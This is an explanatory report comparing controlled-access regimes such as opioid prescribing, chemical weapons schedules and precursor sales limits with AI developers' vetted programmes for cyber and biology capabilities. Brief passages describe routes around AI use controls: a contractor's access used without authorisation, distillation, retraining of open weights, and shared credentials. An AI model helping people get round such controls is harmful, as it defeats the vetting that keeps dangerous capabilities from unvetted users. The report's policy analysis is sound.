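# Precedents for controlled access to dual-use capabilities outside AI

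## What controlled access to a dual-use capability means

Controlled access is any arrangement that lets some people use a good or capability, under conditions, and excludes others. Pharmacies, banks, exporters and laboratories that hold dangerous pathogens all operate under such arrangements. AI developers have more recently built their own, including programmes in which Anthropic and OpenAI vet users before giving them access to restricted capabilities. The older regimes have run long enough to leave a record of violations caught and missed, goods that reached the wrong people, and legitimate users who waited or went without.

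### What makes a capability dual-use

A good or capability is dual-use if it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. Export lawyers use the term more narrowly. EUR-Lex's *Dual use export controls* summarises the EU law, which defines dual-use items as those, including software and technology, with both civil and military purposes. A painkiller that is sold illegally but has no military use is dual-use only in the broader sense.

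In the broad sense, nearly everything is dual-use, including kitchen knives, so the label alone is not a reason to control something. The hard cases are those where misuse and a ban would both do great damage. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), a paper on a method of training language models, calls this problem the "dual-use dilemma" for AI developers. A developer that cannot treat users differently must either release a capability to everyone and accept the misuse, or withhold it from everyone and lose the benefits. Controlled access avoids this dilemma only if someone can separate acceptable users or uses from unacceptable ones without too great a burden.

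### Permission, prohibition, tax and liability

The nearest thing to a general theory comes from administrative law. Biber and Ruhl (2016), in *The Permit Power Revisited*, place permits on a spectrum between exemption, where nobody needs permission, and prohibition, where nobody can get it. A government agency issues a permit by using its discretion under a statute to grant "permission to do that which would otherwise be statutorily prohibited", and a court can review the decision.

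Permits can be general or specific. A general permit allows an activity unless the agency withdraws its approval, whereas under a specific permit each applicant needs the agency's approval first. General permits take little effort to use but give the agency little information. Specific permits provide more information and let the agency tailor conditions, but applicants have to fill in forms and the agency has to review them. Biber and Ruhl think tailoring is worth the effort where an individual activity could cause large harms or benefits.

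A tax raises the price for every buyer, but anyone who pays can get the good, whether they are a chemist or a poisoner. After-the-fact liability also leaves access open, and relies on the threat of a lawsuit or prosecution once harm has happened. That threat does little when the wrongdoer can't be traced, has no money or doesn't care about punishment, or when no payment could repair the damage. Controlled access is the only one of these instruments that involves deciding, before any harm occurs, whether to allow or refuse a particular user or use. Real regimes combine these instruments, and most back up their permissions with criminal penalties.

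Controlled access also includes more than permits. Biber and Ruhl's definition of a permit covers only government agencies. A software company that turns down a customer is controlling access, even though it has not refused a permit and its decision carries no built-in right to judicial review.

### The six working parts, in one pharmacy

Every controlled-access regime has six parts: a definition of what is controlled, a gatekeeper, an eligibility test, a record of use, a sanction and an appeal. A patient in the United States who takes a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, to a pharmacy encounters all six.

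US federal law defines controlled drugs by listing them in five schedules, according to the US Drug Enforcement Administration's *Pharmacist's Manual* (2022). The schedules are based on accepted medical use, potential for abuse and likelihood of dependence. Heroin is in Schedule I, and doctors may not prescribe it. Oxycodone is in Schedule II. A drug's schedule can also depend on the amount. Codeine by itself is in Schedule II, but certain combination products with no more than 90 milligrams of codeine per dose are in Schedule III, and weak codeine cough syrups are in Schedule V.

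A gatekeeper is the person or firm that decides, case by case, who gets access. An oxycodone prescription has at least two, the prescriber and then the pharmacist, as Pharmacy Times' *Be Aware of Corresponding Responsibility* (2019) points out. The pharmacist makes a separate decision and has no duty to fill a prescription of doubtful legitimacy. The DEA decides who may act as a gatekeeper. Manufacturers, distributors, doctors and pharmacies must register with it unless they are exempt, and pharmacies must renew every three years. The agency calls the result a "closed system" of distribution.

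Eligibility depends on purpose. The federal rule, *Purpose of issue of prescription* in the eCFR (the government's continuously updated online text of its regulations), requires that a practitioner acting in the usual course of professional practice issue the prescription for a legitimate medical purpose. A pharmacist cannot observe that purpose directly, but can check the prescription's date, signature, patient name and address, prescriber registration number, drug, strength, quantity and directions for use. Much of the difficulty of controlled access comes from this gap between what matters and what a gatekeeper can check. Banks face the same gap under their know-your-customer (KYC) duty to establish who a customer is, and often what the account is for, before and during service.

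The pharmacy must also keep its records of controlled drugs for at least two years, store those for Schedule II drugs separately, and take a full inventory at least every two years. The number of tablets on the shelf should equal the number received minus the number dispensed, so an employee who steals tablets leaves a discrepancy. Nobody records who takes the pills once the patient has gone home with them.

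The law allows severe sanctions. A pharmacist who fills a prescription while deliberately ignoring a high probability that it is bogus commits a felony and can go to prison. The DEA can also revoke the pharmacy's registration, which bars it from selling controlled drugs. If the agency sees imminent danger to public health or safety, it can suspend the registration immediately, as it did to a Houston pharmacy on November 17, 2021. The final ruling in that case, DEA's *Pharmacy Place, Llc; Decision and Order* (2025), appeared in the Federal Register almost four years later.

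A pharmacy can appeal, but a patient has almost no way to do so. Before an ordinary revocation, the DEA must serve the pharmacy with an order to show cause, and the pharmacy may reply with a plan to correct its conduct, according to DEA's *Administrative actions*. A 2026 opinion of the US District Court for the District of Columbia describes the next steps as a hearing before an administrative law judge, where the DEA bears the burden of persuasion, followed by the agency's final decision and review in a federal appeals court.

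A patient whom a pharmacist turns away can complain to a state board. The Minnesota Board of Pharmacy warns that it cannot resolve urgent problems with getting a prescription and that some reviews have taken a year or longer. According to New Hampshire OPLC's *Pharmacist obligations*, that state's board has told pharmacists that they should at least explain a refusal and the patient's options, and most of the complaints behind that advice concerned controlled drugs. In practice, the patient's quickest option is to try another pharmacy, but a person with a forged prescription would do the same.

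### Enforcement, leakage and burden

Three measures make it possible to compare a pharmacy with an export office or a software company. One is enforcement, which is whether anyone finds and punishes violations. A rule with a heavy penalty but no inspectors scores badly on enforcement.

Leakage is any route by which a restricted good or capability reaches someone the rules exclude. Some routes involve deceiving the gatekeeper. A straw purchaser is an eligible person who buys for someone who is ineligible or wants to stay hidden. Similarly, in ban evasion, a user removed from an online service returns under a new or borrowed account. Diversion is leakage from the legal supply after a lawful release, as when a patient sells prescribed tablets or a thief steals from a pharmacy's safe. The Walther Center notes in its definition that diversion can happen at any level of the distribution system.

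Substitution, unlike diversion, means turning to an uncontrolled source or product when the controlled one is hard to get. A person who cannot obtain oxycodone and buys illegally made fentanyl from a dealer has not diverted anything, because that fentanyl was never in the pharmacy system. Tighter checks at the pharmacy counter can reduce diversion while pushing people towards substitutes. A regulator who tracks only diversion would then judge the checks a success and miss the substitution.

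Leakage is also the hardest of the three to measure, because successful leakage is hidden. The tempting figure is the number of cases caught, but that number is the product of two unknowns:

caught cases = total leakage × share detected

Suppose, with invented figures, that 1,000 diversions occur in one year and investigators find 5 per cent of them, or 50 cases. The next year the agency hires more investigators, diversions fall to 600, and it finds 15 per cent, or 90 cases. The number of cases found has risen by 80 per cent even though diversions have fallen by 40 per cent. The cases found are also not a representative sample. The DEA says it concentrates on violators at the highest level and leaves most investigations to the states, so its files will overrepresent corrupt pharmacies relative to people giving leftover pills to relatives.

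A better measure would not depend on catching anyone. The United States has one for prescription drugs, the National Survey on Drug Use and Health, which asks people what they took. In the 2025 round, 2 per cent of people had misused prescription opioids (Snyder, 2026). SAMHSA, the federal agency behind the survey, also reports where people got the last pain reliever they misused, which comes close to measuring leakage directly.

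Even so, misuse and leakage are different quantities. The *2025 NSDUH companion report* (2026) defines misuse to include taking one's own prescription in greater amounts, or for longer, than the doctor directed, even though the drug never leaves the person entitled to it. The survey's 2 per cent is also higher than the DEA's estimated diversion rates for 2026, which Pain News Network's *Illicit Use of Rx Opioids Down Significantly* gives as 0.53 per cent for hydrocodone and 0.69 per cent for oxycodone. These figures need not conflict, since the survey counts people and the DEA's rates describe drugs, but someone could choose between them to make the problem look larger or smaller.

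Burden is the delay, cost, refusal, exclusion and loss of privacy that controls impose on legitimate users. In a January notice, DEA (2026) recorded that many commenters blamed cuts in national production quotas for delays and trips to several pharmacies to fill legitimate prescriptions for oxycodone and hydrocodone. People who write to a regulator are not a random sample, so the comments show that the burden exists but not how large it is. Biber and Ruhl observe that permit costs weigh most on small actors because much of the cost is the same whatever the applicant's size, while incumbents who already know the process renew more easily.

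### Structured access to AI models

Shevlane (2022), in *Structured Access*, applied this idea to AI. He defined structured access as a controlled interaction between an AI system and its user, built by technical and often bureaucratic means, that lets people use the system but prevents them from doing harm with it or getting around the restrictions. Users work with the model through an interface the developer controls and never receive a copy. Some later papers use the term only for the strictest level of access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), for example, would allow anonymous use of low-risk systems and limit "structured access" to vetted organisations and purposes at the frontier. Shevlane's broader definition also covers an ordinary account with enforced rules.

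Shevlane's own example from outside AI is the laboratory that prints DNA to order. Researchers send in a sequence and receive the physical DNA, while the laboratory keeps the printer. Because a customer could in theory order material for a bioweapon, the laboratory has to screen orders. Once printers become cheap enough for customers to own, this screening will no longer cover everyone. Shevlane notes that this prospect has led to calls for hardware locks on what the machines can print.

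Use controls, one of the two kinds of control that structured access needs, govern who may use the system, for what, and how. Shevlane gives the example of a developer who does not want a language model giving medical diagnoses. The developer could build the control into the software by removing medical text from the training data, or use a procedural control by vetting users and turning away those who want diagnoses. OpenAI's early rules for GPT-3, its 2020 language model, were largely procedural. OpenAI allowed keyword extraction, forbade spam, and reviewed uses such as writing social media posts case by case. It could monitor users and cut off those who broke the rules.

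Controls on modification and reproduction stop users from escaping the use controls by altering the system or building another. Without them, a user who holds the model can retrain it to do what the developer trained it not to do. A paying customer can also copy a model without stealing it, by collecting its outputs and training a weaker model on them, which is called distillation. Shevlane suggests a quota on queries, which would slow the copying but also constrain honest customers with a lot of work to do.

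The reach of either kind of control depends on where the model runs. A hosted model runs on the provider's or a cloud company's servers, and people use it over the internet. Each request passes through machines the provider controls, so the provider can log it, refuse it or close the account. Shevlane's *Sharing Powerful AI Models* connects this to the Collingridge dilemma, the idea that a technology's effects are already irreversible by the time they are apparent. In the paper's account, a developer who discovers serious harm can still withdraw a hosted model or narrow what it does.

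A model has open weights when anyone can download and run its trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. The developer cannot recall the copies or see what people do with them. People denied access to a hosted model can also use an open-weight one instead, which is substitution in the sense above. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), a paper on giving cyber defenders privileged access to AI, concedes that its controls mainly suit proprietary models, while open-weight models such as DeepSeek's have sometimes been highly competitive with them.

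Controlled access to AI can lack some of the six parts that a pharmacy has in full. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten programmes that give academics access to frontier models. Nine stated explicitly who was eligible. Six did not state how long access lasted, seven reported no measure of use or outcome, and between five and seven left liability unassigned. These programmes exist to distribute research resources rather than to contain a dangerous capability, so the gaps are less alarming than they would be at a pharmacy. But they leave outsiders little information about what happened after a researcher got access.

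## How AI developers now vet users for restricted capabilities

Anthropic's and OpenAI's rules for cybersecurity work are much fuller than the terms of those academic programmes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) points out that a request to find vulnerabilities in code could come from a programmer who wants to fix them or from someone planning a break-in. The two requests may be worded identically, so both companies check who is asking as well as what they ask for.

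According to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), its generally available Claude models have safeguards that "block most cyber work". Ordinary customers can still use Claude to review code, patch known flaws and sort through security alerts. Those who analyse malware or want to confirm that an attacker could exploit a flaw are likely to have requests blocked by classifiers, which are automated filters. Vetted customers get looser filters and can also use Claude Mythos, a line of models that Anthropic does not offer to the general public.

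### Project Glasswing and the contractor incident

Anthropic first released Mythos through Project Glasswing to organisations it had chosen. The project began in spring 2026 with about 50 participants, including Microsoft, Nvidia and Google, which used Claude Mythos Preview to test their defences. On June 2 Anthropic added 150 more organisations, including power, water, healthcare and communications companies, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

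*Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026) reported that the partners had by then found more than 10,000 high or critical security flaws. That number is better evidence of the model's ability to find flaws than of anyone's safety, because a flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a patch and gets people to install it. On October 8, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

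In April 2026, people were also reported to have used Claude Mythos Preview without authorisation through a contractor's access. The details come from one news report, which is stronger evidence that this route exists than of how many people used it or what they did. Vetting organisations more carefully would do little to prevent this kind of leak, because the contractor's access is genuine. A developer would need some control over the people, devices and credentials through which each organisation gets access. Anthropic's current rules include several such controls, although Anthropic does not link them to the April incident.

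### The three tiers of the Cyber Verification Program

Alongside Glasswing, Anthropic ran a Cyber Verification Program that gave vetted security professionals a single level of access. On October 6, 2026, it relaunched the program with three tiers and began moving Glasswing's members into the highest one. The table lists the terms in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* as of early December.

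| Tier | Work it covers | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, confirming reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and offensive tools | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids, research into the most severe techniques | Organisations | 25 | None |

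Penetration testers and red teams attack a system with its owner's permission to find out how a real intruder would get in. The access tier depends on the applicant's work, not on the applicant's importance. Running a power grid doesn't by itself qualify a company for Specialized Access, and Anthropic thinks Defense Access suits most such companies. Every tier excludes extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data, physical damage, election interference and any request with a stated malicious intent.

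Defense Access is much more open than Glasswing. An independent researcher or bug bounty hunter (someone who finds flaws for rewards) can apply from an ordinary paid plan and, once approved, use the current Mythos models. About six months earlier, Anthropic had limited their predecessor to a few dozen organisations.

Anthropic requires an identity check for all applicants. Individuals need a physical government photo ID and a phone with a camera, since Anthropic may ask for a live selfie. Someone applying for an organisation also gives its legal name, address and registration number. Like a bank's know-your-customer checks, these checks don't reveal what an applicant intends to do. Anthropic also asks applicants to describe their security work, and asks for proof of that work for Red Team Access.

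Other rules address stolen or shared logins. Defense Access organisations must attest that they use multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password, and that they replace their API keys at least every seven days. An API key is a secret string that lets a program use a model under somebody's account, so anyone who copies the key can use the account too. From December 15, 2026, Defense Access will also require phishing-resistant authentication and will no longer allow long-lived keys.

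Red Team applicants must attest to more safeguards, including background checks, limits on outgoing network traffic and organisation-controlled devices. Specialized Access adds single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices.

Anthropic can enforce some of these rules in software. In Claude Console, its service for programmers, a workspace stays inactive until its settings meet the requirements. But settings can't show whether a firm ran a proper background check on a new employee. Anthropic relies on the firm's attestation for that, and on the threat of removal if it turns out to be false.

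### A small testing firm applies for Red Team Access

A hypothetical firm with eight employees tests the networks of hospitals and small banks. It registered as a business 18 months ago, and two of its testers hold the OSCP, a certification in offensive security. Claude keeps blocking their attempts to turn a flaw into a working exploit, so the owner decides to apply for Red Team Access.

The firm needs a Claude Console or Claude Enterprise account because Anthropic does not offer this tier on its Team plan. The owner, who administers the account, submits one application for the whole firm.

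An established testing firm can prove itself with a single item in its own name. A recent credit in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, is enough, as is a recognised testing accreditation such as CREST. Our firm has neither, so it must use the route for smaller firms and meet all of the following conditions:

- a business registration at least one year old
- public information about its testing services
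- at least two testers with offensive security certifications
- a redacted test report, statement of work or client reference from the past 12 months

The firm barely qualifies. It would have failed, however skilled its staff, if it had registered only eight months ago or if one of its two certified testers had just resigned. One recent CVE credit in the firm's name would have made up for either shortfall.

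The reviewers want evidence they can check independently, such as an entry in a certification directory. A LinkedIn profile or a screenshot is usually not enough. Complete documents do not guarantee approval, and the owner cannot edit the application after sending it. While Anthropic considers the Red Team request, the firm receives Defense Access if it qualifies.

By default, membership covers security work on the member's own code, products and infrastructure, so a penetration-testing firm with Red Team approval still can't use Claude for its main business, which is testing its clients' systems. For that, it needs a separate approval to offer a "managed service", in which its staff operate Claude and the client receives only finished work that the staff have reviewed. The client may not prompt the model or see its raw output. Anthropic aims to decide on these applications in about a week,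 so a firm that waits for its Red Team approval before applying should expect at least three weeks in total. If it uses its new access on a hospital's network before the second approval, Anthropic can remove it from the programme.

The owner then has to assign the access to a particular workspace and add only people from the team named in the application. Red Team applicants attest on the application form that they replace their API keys every seven days, but the setup instructions for Claude Console are stricter and require them to turn API keys off. Every administrator of the account takes up one of the 75 places. A firm of eight won't reach the limit, but a large firm that exceeds it loses access in all its workspaces until it removes someone.

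### Records, refusals and removal

Members must normally let Anthropic retain their data so that it can monitor for misuse. Organisations that already have an exemption for certain models can keep it for internal work. By default, the programme also requires that people can review the flags raised by automated monitoring. Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service through which Amazon's customers use Claude, does not yet support that review, so only organisations with an exemption can use the programme there. A developer that retains the data can examine what a user asked for and what the model produced, a much more detailed record than a pharmacy's count of tablets.

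The checklist does not decide every application. An earlier October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed broader grounds for refusal. Anthropic considers whether someone could divert the capability, and whether an organisation's legal environment creates a risk that others could compel access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or law enforcement customers. Our invented firm could therefore be refused because of its location or customers, even if its paperwork were flawless.

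Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw access at any time, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that violates its policies. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, preferably with better evidence. But Anthropic does not provide for a hearing or court review, both of which a pharmacy can get.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI started earlier and relied more on automated checks. It launched Trusted Access for Cyber as a pilot on February 5, 2026, alongside the GPT-5.3-Codex model. Individuals could verify their identity to have fewer requests blocked, while a more permissive route was open by invitation only. On April 14 OpenAI announced that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. For customers in the highest tiers, it also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a model trained to refuse less security work.

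OpenAI's April announcement, *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026), takes a different approach from Project Glasswing. OpenAI did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It proposed to use objective criteria, such as strong identity verification, and to automate the decisions over time. This approach makes access less dependent on fame or connections, but it relies heavily on identity. Identity checks are easier to automate than judgements about purpose, but a criminal with a valid passport and no record would pass them.

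In practice, OpenAI still approves users of its most permissive models case by case. Since August it has divided its access programme, now called Daybreak, into Blue for most defenders and Red for advanced offensive testing. Individuals can apply only for Blue. Under OpenAI's rules as of late November, organisations need separate approval for Red and another for GPT-6 Cyber. Even on OpenAI's newest general models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol, Blue members get the same safeguards as everyone else.

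OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives a rare measurement of how much difference an access tier makes. OpenAI tested how many requests for advanced offensive work, such as bypassing authentication or chaining exploits, each model completed. The general model GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5 per cent with its ordinary safeguards and 2.0 per cent with Blue access. GPT-5.6-Cyber, which requires Red access, completed 95.0 per cent. For this kind of work, almost all of the restriction therefore lies between Blue and Red. OpenAI chose requests well beyond the everyday defensive work that Blue is for, so the test doesn't measure how useful Blue is for that work.

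OpenAI is stricter than Anthropic about how individuals log in. Axios' *OpenAI gives users option to ditch passwords* (2026) reported in April that OpenAI planned stronger login rules for members, as hackers increasingly targeted AI accounts. The rule that followed requires a passkey (a cryptographic credential that replaces a password) stored on a physical security key. OpenAI said the rule would apply to individual members from September 1, but its help pages later gave existing members until October 1. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, members who don't comply keep their ChatGPT accounts but return to standard access.

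An individual applicant now has to register a hardware key before the identity check can begin. The passkey cannot leave the device, so a remote thief can't log in with a stolen password, and an approved user can't share access by sending a friend the login details. But the key doesn't prove who is at the keyboard, because the user could still hand it over, or log in and let the friend type.

Like Anthropic, OpenAI bars members from using their access to serve customers. Companies that want to do so can apply to a separate partner programme, which OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* describes as a way to bring its cyber models into security products and managed services.

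Applicants have little recourse after a failed identity check. OpenAI's support staff can't override the result or explain the checks behind it, though the system sometimes allows another attempt. OpenAI also removed Blue access from some individuals after a technical fault in its verification process. It apologised and invited them to reapply under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access. False refusals and identity checks do more harm to people whom these programmes never admit.

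### Equivalent programmes in biology

The biology programmes are narrower and focus more on institutions than on individuals. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is for selected institutions that already have service agreements with the company. It lets models give more detailed answers on dual-use topics while still blocking anything associated with weapons.

OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* describes another route, open to organisations that can verify their identity and show a research purpose consistent with their institution's mission. A vaccine laboratory that wants help with vaccine research would easily meet the second requirement, but a marketing agency that wants help with virus research would not. OpenAI can learn more about an applicant's purpose this way than from a passport check, though a dishonest employee of the vaccine laboratory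 would still benefit from the laboratory's reputation.

OpenAI tries to deal with that employee through the contract. The organisation declares that it has channels for reporting misconduct and controls on insider risk, such as periodic access reviews, and that it has named someone to oversee use of the programme. It must tell OpenAI within 24 hours of any suspected misuse or unauthorised access. OpenAI can suspend access at its sole discretion and without a refund. If a breach of the terms leads to a third-party claim, the organisation must also cover OpenAI's costs, unless it is a government body that the law prevents from agreeing to this. Lavinda found that many of the academic programmes left this liability unassigned.

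OpenAI reserves its most capable biology model, GPT-Rosalind, for a separate programme. It also offers advanced capabilities to vetted developers building tools against biological threats, as described in *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense*.

Anthropic's biology access was less developed in August 2026, when it published *Expanding support for scientists*. Its generally available Fable models still blocked professional questions about biology and drug development, so researchers in those fields had to use the Opus models instead. Anthropic was setting up a programme with the US government to give life scientists access to Mythos-class models, and had enrolled the first participants. Membership of the Cyber Verification Program relaxes only the cyber safeguards, so it does not unblock biology questions.

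### The government's part in deciding who qualifies

Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access, its highest cyber tier, "in collaboration with the US government". Applicants must show that they have authority to test systems of national importance, and must list the activities that Red Team Access doesn't allow them to carry out. Anthropic's rules don't specify what the government checks, whether it can veto an applicant, or how long the process takes.

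There has been similar confusion over who qualifies for the government's "trusted partner" list. A company that doesn't know the criteria can't tell whether to gather more evidence, change its security arrangements or give up. This uncertainty particularly matters to organisations outside the United States. In October Anthropic said it was still working with the government to make more organisations eligible, both in the United States and abroad.

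## Controlling chemicals and their precursors by list

Chemical regulators usually start with the item, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic start by vetting the applicant. Regulators publish a list, and anyone who makes, holds or sells something on it has duties that don't apply to other chemicals. A factory manager or a shop assistant can check whether a product is listed without guessing at anyone's motives. But people who want to evade the rules can also use the list to find out what the rules don't cover.

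### The three schedules and the general purpose criterion

The Chemical Weapons Convention, a treaty that took effect in April 1997, bans chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague checks whether member states comply, using three lists in the treaty called schedules. Schedule 1 contains the most toxic chemicals with a history as weapons and some of their precursors, the ingredients that become part of the finished chemical. India's National Authority CWC, which applies the treaty there, describes Schedule 2 as precursors to chemical weapons and Schedule 3 as dual-use chemicals.

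Under the criteria in the OPCW's *Annex on Chemicals*, a chemical can qualify for Schedule 1 because of its history as a weapon, or because its structure closely resembles that of a listed chemical and it is likely to have comparable properties. In principle, the second criterion lets governments list a chemical before anyone uses it as a weapon.

Governments collect information from companies and declare it to the OPCW. The duties are strictest for Schedule 1 and much lighter for Schedule 3. Under the UK government's guide for companies, *Chemical Weapons Convention* (2025), a site must declare its plans for the coming year if it will produce more than 30 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical. Inspectors then visit declared sites to verify the declarations. According to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), the OPCW can also carry out a challenge inspection on request, investigate an alleged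 attack, and send samples to a network of independent laboratories.

The schedules determine what governments must declare, while the general purpose criterion determines what is illegal. Under this criterion, every toxic chemical is a weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose. The exception applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A waterworks may store a toxic gas to disinfect drinking water, but the same gas in an artillery shell is a chemical weapon, whether or not it appears in a schedule.

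Like the pharmacist's test of a legitimate medical purpose, this criterion covers what matters but is hard to check. The schedules are easier to check, but can still be difficult. Kelle, a former OPCW policy officer, points out in *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (2022) that some entries describe whole families of molecules. A chemist can tell whether a substance belongs to such a family, but many of the officials who apply the treaty are not chemists.

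### Nerve agents missing from the list

On March 4, 2018, an attacker poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian spy, and his daughter in Salisbury, England, with a novichok, one of a group of nerve agents that Soviet scientists had reportedly developed decades earlier. The chemical was not listed in the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. The OPCW's scientific advisers had looked into novichoks in 2011 but could not verify the published claims about them. In June 2018, the same chemical fatally poisoned someone in nearby Amesbury.

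The United States, Canada and the Netherlands formally proposed an addition to Schedule 1 on October 16, 2018. The OPCW's Executive Council approved it in January 2019, but Russia objected within the 90 days the treaty allows. Russia had also made its own proposals, which the council had rejected as a package. The dispute therefore went to the full conference of member states, which adopted the joint proposal and a modified Russian one on November 27, 2019.

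The first change to the schedules since the treaty took effect added three families of chemicals and one individual chemical, according to OPCW's *Declarations Handbook* (2022). Costanzi Research gives June 7, 2020 as the date the change would enter into force, 27 months after the Salisbury attack.

The attack breached the treaty because the general purpose criterion covers unlisted poisons. But while these agents were missing from the schedules, states had no duty to declare them as Schedule 1 chemicals or open the relevant sites to inspection. Adding them produced information that the general ban had not. According to the page for the *Handbook on Chemicals* from India's National Authority CWC, the 2024 edition of the OPCW's catalogue of declared chemicals includes 84 newly listed Schedule 1 chemicals.

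The rival proposals also show how hard it is to decide how broad a list's entries should be. The joint proposal described two chemical families so broadly that even a partial count gives about 300 billion possible molecules. Critics, including Russia, objected that some of these molecules might not be very toxic. Russia's version of the same two families covered seven molecules. A broad entry is harder to evade than a narrow one, but it is also harder to apply and can burden people who work with harmless chemicals related to a poison.

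In August 2020, about 11 weeks after the change took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with another novichok. It combined features of two of the new entries but was covered by neither. Kelle concludes that "no list, no matter how long and sophisticated, will ever be complete".

A longer list would not have resolved the dispute that followed. In October 2021 the United Kingdom and 44 other states used a treaty procedure to question Russia about the poisoning. Russia replied with a long set of documents that did not answer their questions. The following month 55 states repeated the request, but they had not sought a challenge inspection by the time Kelle wrote. He doubts an inspection would have established who was responsible, and expects it would have divided the member states further.

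### Rules for products that anyone might buy

Precursors are harder to control when they are ingredients of household products such as cold medicine and garden supplies, because weapons inspectors can visit chemical plants but cannot inspect every home.

The EU's Regulation 2019/1148, which has applied since February 2021, divides explosives precursors into two lists, one restricted and the other left on open sale. Members of the public may not buy or possess chemicals on the restricted list above set concentrations, although a member state may license people to use somewhat stronger products. Farmers and other professional users can buy restricted chemicals, but the seller must check the buyer's identity, line of business and intended use, and keep the information for 18 months.

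Sellers must report suspicious transactions involving substances on either list within 24 hours. A customer might attract suspicion by asking for an unusual quantity or being unable to explain its intended use. This rule takes account of the buyer's behaviour, which a list can't do, but it depends on the judgement of sales staff. The regulation also addresses the problem of lag by allowing a member state to restrict an unlisted substance if it has reasonable grounds to believe that people could make explosives from it. The member state must then inform the European Commission.

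Each time the United States tightened its controls on ephedrine and pseudoephedrine, which are ingredients of ordinary medicines, illegal methamphetamine producers quickly switched to a source that the rules still left open. *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?* (Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg, 2013) describes the sequence. A 1988 law covered bulk powder but not processed forms such as tablets. A 1993 law restricted over-the-counter ephedrine products. In 1996 Congress tightened the rules for sales above 24 grams, and in 2000 it lowered the threshold to 9 grams, but both laws exempted blister packs.

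Thirty-five US states restricted sales of cold medicines containing pseudoephedrine between 2004 and 2006. They limited how much a customer could buy and made shops keep the products behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required identification, and 24 required a logbook to stop customers from getting around the limit through repeat purchases. Federal law extended similar rules to the whole country in 2006, limiting each customer to 9 grams of pseudoephedrine a month (*Willingness-To-Accept Pharmaceutical Retail Inconvenience*). Because the limit applies to each person, organised groups of buyers can still accumulate a large amount.

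### What the controls did to the methamphetamine market

*The War on Drugs* (Dobkin and Nicosia, 2009) examines the sudden loss of precursors in 1995, when the US government closed large wholesale suppliers. A later study by Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg examines the limits on shop sales of cold medicines.

| | Supplier closures, 1995 | Retail limits, 2004–2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Before and after in California, with other drugs as a comparison | States that acted at different times |
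| Price | Tripled | No clear change |
| Purity | Fell from 90 to 20 per cent | No fall |
| Drug use | Down 55 per cent among people under arrest | No clear change in workplace or hospital tests |
| Recovery | Price in 4 months, most other measures within 18 | Lab discoveries still low after a year |

The 1995 closures also halved amphetamine-related hospital admissions and cut treatment admissions by 35 per cent. Admissions for heroin, cocaine and marijuana did not change, so a general shift in drug use or hospital practice is a less likely explanation. However, Dobkin and Nicosia found no evidence of a substantial fall in property or violent crime.

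Before-and-after studies can't easily separate the effects of events that happen close together. In their research review *Does Regulating Drug Precursors Affect Illicit Drug Markets?* (2025), Giommoni, Stuart Jepsen and Murray also credit a federal precursor law, which they date to 1995, with large falls in hospital admissions in California. The two interventions may well be credited with the same fall.

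The study of retail limits deals with this problem by using the different dates on which states acted. Its basic equation is:

Y<sub>st</sub> = β × OTC<sub>st</sub> + α<sub>s</sub> + γ<sub>t</sub> + ε<sub>st</sub>

Here Y is an outcome, such as the number of labs that police discovered in state *s* during month *t*. OTC is 0 before the state's limits on over-the-counter medicines took effect and 1 afterwards, and β is the estimated effect of those limits. The term α accounts for lasting differences between states, γ for changes that affected every state in the same month, and ε for the remaining variation. Controlling for the national trend matters because lab discoveries had started to fall before most states acted, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have attributed the whole decline to the laws.

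In the version that also allows each state its own trend, the limits reduced discoveries by about 5 labs a month, or 36 per cent, from an average of 13.9. The labs that disappeared tended to be small, so production capacity fell less, by about 26 per cent.

As with diversion cases, a change in the share of labs that police find would distort these figures. That share may have risen because some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the logbooks. If it did, the actual number of labs fell by more than 36 per cent.

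Workplace drug tests suggest that any effect on drug use was small. The estimated effect was close to zero, and the margin of error was narrow enough that a change of more than 10 per cent in the rate of positive tests is unlikely. These data end in April 2006, so they provide little evidence about the states that acted last. The hospital results run until the end of 2007 and also show no clear change, but they are less precise.

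The likely explanation is that imports from Mexico replaced the methamphetamine made in small domestic labs, which had supplied only a minority of the US market. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount of methamphetamine seized at the south-western border rose by 19 per cent and the number of labs seized in Mexico rose by 35 per cent. Dobkin and colleagues still count the loss of domestic labs as a gain for people living nearby, though not for methamphetamine users, because the labs produce toxic waste.

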